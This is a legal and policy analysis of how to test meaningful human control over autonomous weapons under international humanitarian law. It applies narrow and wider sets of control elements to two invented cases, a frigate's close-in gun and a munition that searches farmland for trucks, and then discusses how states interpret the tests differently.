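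The ability to intervene is a borderline case. All five sources mention it, so it would have been in the narrow set under a looser rule. But three of them treat it only as a factor, which a commander can consider and then decide to do without.

The narrow set excludes understanding of the weapon only because the EU's sentences on control do not mention it. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component of meaningful human control". This is persuasive, since someone who does not know what triggers a weapon can hardly assess what it will do.

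Each element needs a test that a weapon's use can pass or fail, and a question that an inspector or military lawyer could ask the people involved.

| Set | Element | Test | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Judgement | Before the weapon can strike, a person has assessed the attack's expected effects, including civilian harm. | Who made the assessment, when, and what did they know about the area? |
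| Narrow | Control | People have taken measures that keep the weapon's strikes within that assessment. | What would stop the weapon from striking something that nobody had considered? |
| Narrow | Accountability | A named person answers for the decision to use the weapon. | Who authorised the use, and what could that person have changed? |
| Wider | Understanding | The people who plan and order the attack know what triggers the weapon and how it tends to fail. | Can they name a civilian object that the weapon might mistake for a target? |
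| Wider | Testing and legal review | Engineers and lawyers have examined this version of the weapon for conditions like those of the mission. | Which software version did they examine, and where did the tests take place? |
| Wider | Types of target | The weapon attacks only types of target that planners chose for this mission. | Which civilian objects also match the target profile? |
| Wider | Area and duration | The weapon cannot strike outside a set area or after a set time. | Who set the limits, and what did they base them on? |
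| Wider | Changes to the mission | The weapon cannot materially change its targets, area or time unless a person authorises it. | Which settings can the software change after launch? |
| Wider | Intervention | A person can stop the weapon during its operation if a further strike would be unlawful. | How long would it take to notice the problem and stop the weapon? |

The United States accepts a duty to assess expected effects but rejects a duty to determine that each use will comply with the law. The test for judgement therefore requires only the assessment, though the ICRC would ask for more.

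If the use of a weapon fails any of the narrow tests, people do not control the weapon in the sense that all five sources share. Failing one of the six additional tests is less conclusive, because some of the sources let commanders consider the circumstances, but the force should at least have to explain why it went ahead.

The last four rows of the comparison fall outside both sets, since only one source requires each of them. In the summary of its working paper, the ICRC (2026) says that any future binding instrument will need two of them: the ban on targeting people and the restriction to military objectives by nature. After the joint statement of September 2025, Article 36 called the ban critical for protecting civilians but thought the gap was unlikely to close in the near term (*UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*). Human Rights Watch also wants the ban, but told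 the expert group that this change could wait for negotiations. The American directive and the European fund already treat weapons that target people more strictly than others, so a later common set might include some restriction on them, if not a full ban.

### A ship's close-in gun

The details of both test weapons are invented, although armed forces have similar ones.

A frigate on the open sea has a gun that destroys incoming missiles within 1.5 kilometres. In automatic mode, the gun fires at anything approaching in a set sector below 300 metres and at more than 200 metres a second. An airliner below 300 metres would normally be landing, at less than half that speed, and the ship's helicopter is slower still. The captain switches on automatic mode when an attack seems likely, and a standing order requires the officer on watch to renew the decision every four hours. Neither the gun itself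 nor anyone aboard can change its software at sea.

A gun like this falls within the characterisation the expert group adopted, even though it normally targets missiles. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the text as covering systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The gun has that capability because it could hit a crewed aircraft.

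The gun passes the narrow tests. The captain has assessed what it might hit and where its shells might fall. The sector, speed threshold and short range limit its fire to what the captain assessed, and the captain is accountable for the decision to switch it on.

Understanding deserves the closest look of the six additional tests. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate *Jarrett* had its close-in gun in automatic mode when the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, strips of material that confuse a missile's radar. The *Jarrett*'s gun fired at the chaff, and some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. A crew that knows about this kind of error can keep friendly ships out of the gun's sector or switch the gun off before those ships release chaff. Suppose the invented frigate's crew has trained for this, and engineers and lawyers have examined the gun for use on the open sea.

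The gun then passes the other tests too. Its target profile is narrow, its range limits the area, and the four-hour rule limits the duration. It passes the test for intervention because an officer can switch it off between attacks. It would fail a stricter test that required a chance to stop every burst, as would every other gun that has only a few seconds to fire.

The result changes if the frigate enters a busy port with the gun still in automatic mode. The captain assessed the gun's use over empty sea, but shells that miss could now land in the town. Nobody has assessed that harm, and none of the settings prevents it. This use fails the narrow tests for judgement and control, although the gun is working correctly and the captain remains accountable.

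### A munition that searches for vehicles

An army wants to destroy supply trucks 200 kilometres behind the front. Its munition flies for an hour to the search area, then searches 60 square kilometres of farmland for up to three hours. It attacks one model of six-wheeled military truck and carries a single warhead. Planners studied images taken four hours before launch, estimated the expected farm traffic, and drew the search area's boundary to avoid two villages. The radio link works only for the first 80 kilometres, and the software cannot change the mission. A brigade commander signs the launch order.

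The engineers tested the seeker on a desert range using only military vehicles. The planners know that the seeker compares outlines and heat, but they do not know which local lorries it might mistake for the truck.

This launch also passes the narrow set. People assessed the expected effects, used the target profile, boundary and time limit to contain them, and named a commander who answers for the decision. The assessment is weak because nobody knows how often the seeker will mistake a lorry for a truck, but the narrow set requires only that someone make one. A careful inspector could challenge the assessment by asking what the planners knew, but a government that wanted to approve the launch could still defend it.

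| Element | Gun on the open sea | Munition over farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Meets | Meets, on weak information |
| Control | Meets | Meets, through settings alone |
| Accountability | Meets | Meets |
| Understanding | Meets | Fails |
| Testing and legal review | Meets | Fails |
| Types of target | Meets | Meets |
| Area and duration | Meets | Meets |
| Changes to the mission | Meets | Meets |
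| Intervention | Meets, between attacks | Fails |

The munition therefore passes the narrow set but fails three of the six additional tests, while the gun passes every test. The munition's failures in understanding and testing have the same cause, and the army could probably correct both by running trials among ordinary farm vehicles. If the seeker still could not tell a grain lorry from the military truck, the planners could at least calculate how many wrongful strikes to expect.

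The inability to intervene is harder to fix. By the end of the search, the planners' images are eight hours old. At the invented rate used earlier for farmland, there is about a one-in-three chance that something important has changed. The army could send an aircraft to relay the radio signal. If it had such an aircraft and didn't use it, it would have no good explanation for being unable to intervene. If enemy air defences made a relay impossible, the ICRC would ask whether another weapon could do the job.

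Newer images would also help, more than a shorter search would. Images taken half an hour before launch would be four and a half hours old at the end of the full search, while the old images would be six hours old after a search of only one hour. The munition would still fail the test for intervention, because neither change would allow anyone to stop it, but either would strengthen the army's case for accepting that failure.

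The tests for area and duration and for types of target have a different weakness. The munition passes them because it has limits, but it would also pass with an area of 6,000 square kilometres. Only the follow-up question, about what the planners based the limits on, would reveal the problem with such a launch. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026) note in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* that the ICRC has asked for a firmer limit, under which forces would use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. This would rule out the farmland launch whatever the size of the area, but the other four sources do not require it.

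### Shared words and different meanings

Governments could accept all nine tests and still disagree about what passes them. A year before the expert group adopted its elements, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) listed how to ensure human control among states' main disagreements. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes an approach that keeps a "rhetorical commitment to human control" but leaves "ample room for interpretation". Russia would let each state choose its own methods. A Russian officer might therefore count the launch order as a measure of control, while a British officer would point to the munition's boundary and time limit.

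The questions reduce this problem because they require factual answers. One question is what would stop the munition from striking something nobody had considered. A launch order is a poor answer because the munition cannot process it. The boundary is a better answer, and an inspector can check whether it works.

Some disagreement will remain even when everybody has the same facts, and the compendium by Persi Paoli and colleagues is useful then. UNIDIR developed it with military, technical and legal experts. Its scenarios are set on land, at sea and in the air, and cover wars between states and wars involving armed groups. Governments can apply their own doctrine to a scenario, change its details and compare their conclusions. The compendium offers no legal conclusions. UNODA lists four morning workshops during the expert group's final session at which delegates could work through some of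 the scenarios.

Persi Paoli and colleagues also cite earlier UNIDIR research, which found that many disagreements about how IHL applies to autonomous weapons are older disagreements about IHL itself that the new weapons make worse. This helps to explain why the common words mean different things. Two lawyers may reach opposite conclusions about the farmland launch because they have never agreed on how much civilian harm is excessive.

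Changing one fact at a time can locate the disagreement. Suppose that one lawyer approves the launch and another rejects it:

1. Give the munition a working radio link. If the second lawyer now approves, the two were disagreeing about intervention.
2. If the second lawyer still objects, add successful trials among farm vehicles. Approval at this stage means that the remaining dispute was about testing and understanding.
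3. If the objection remains, replace the munition with a pilot who bombs a particular truck, with the same expected harm to civilians. A lawyer who rejects that attack too is objecting to the harm, and no definition of human control will settle the matter.

This method has limits. A government may answer candidly in a workshop but differently in negotiations, or refuse to answer. Scenarios can show where two governments differ, but only an agreed rule can oblige either to change what it does.

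### Whether the narrow set adds anything to the law

The best version of this objection is Türkiye's final statement that control and human judgement add no standard to existing IHL. The rules on precautions already require people to assess an attack, and commanders are already responsible for their orders. A narrow set of elements that all five sources accept might add no new requirements.

Most of this is true, and it is probably why the sources agree. But restating a rule can make it easier to apply. The CCW's amended protocol on mines repeats the prohibition on indiscriminate use and adds technical requirements that armies can follow in the field. Entering port with the frigate's gun in automatic mode would probably be illegal under existing law, but a lawyer would have to argue that from general rules. The officer on watch only needs to ask, before the gun fires, whether anyone has assessed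 its use in the port.

The test for control may also be stricter than some governments think the law is. Under Israel's outcome test, a munition that happened to strike only lawful targets would be acceptable even if nothing had kept it within the planners' assessment, but its launch would not satisfy the narrow set.

The objection would be much stronger if governments adopted only the narrow set, because the farmland munition meets that set even though it has no reliable tests or means of recall. Any significant new restriction would have to come from the wider set. States may agree on those measures more easily than the legal arguments suggest. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that UNIDIR found considerable interest among states in concrete compliance measures, even though states may not be ready to agree on a single interpretation of the law.

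### One list for many kinds of weapon

The functional definition covers landmines, missile interceptors and radar-seeking munitions. Lundgren and Wood argue that it is too broad to be useful without refinement, and that it might include a dog trained to attack. They make the same complaint about the characterisation from September 2026, since a system that shoots down drones can cause deaths when the debris falls on houses. A single list of requirements seems unlikely to suit everything in such a wide category.

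Lundgren and Wood's solution is to define weapons differently for different purposes. In their example, a yellow Labrador can be defined by its species and genes or as a dog for retrieving shot birds. A geneticist needs the first definition and a hunter the second, and neither is wrong. For autonomous weapons, they propose a simple base definition that does not prejudge whether the weapons exist, what they attack or whether people can control them. Lawyers, engineers and officials would then add the features that matter for their own tasks.

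Although Lundgren and Wood are writing about definitions of weapons, the same structure suits definitions of control. The narrow set can serve as the base, and the six additional elements can vary with the weapon and the task:

- For a ship's gun, intervention could mean the ability to switch it off between attacks, and the time limit could follow the threat.
- For a munition that searches an area, the rule could limit the age of the planners' information and require a radio link where one is feasible.
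- For a decision about funding or buying a weapon, the most important questions concern design, such as whether the weapon has a receiver and whether its software can change the target profile. Nobody can assess a particular attack at that stage.
- For an investigation after a strike, the inspector would begin with who authorised the use, which software version the weapon carried and what the planners knew.

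Lundgren and Wood recognise a serious risk in tailoring when they criticise the older British definition of autonomous weapons for apparently serving a political aim. A government could likewise tailor a definition of control by deciding that intervention is unimportant for the weapon it has just bought.

Two restrictions would make this harder. Governments could add to the narrow set or adjust the additional tests for a class of weapon, but they could not remove judgement, control or accountability. They would also have to agree with other governments on each class and its thresholds, much as Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest for exceptions to their default rule. A navy could then keep a gun that reacts within five seconds, but an army could not use that exception for a munition that searches farmland for three hours.
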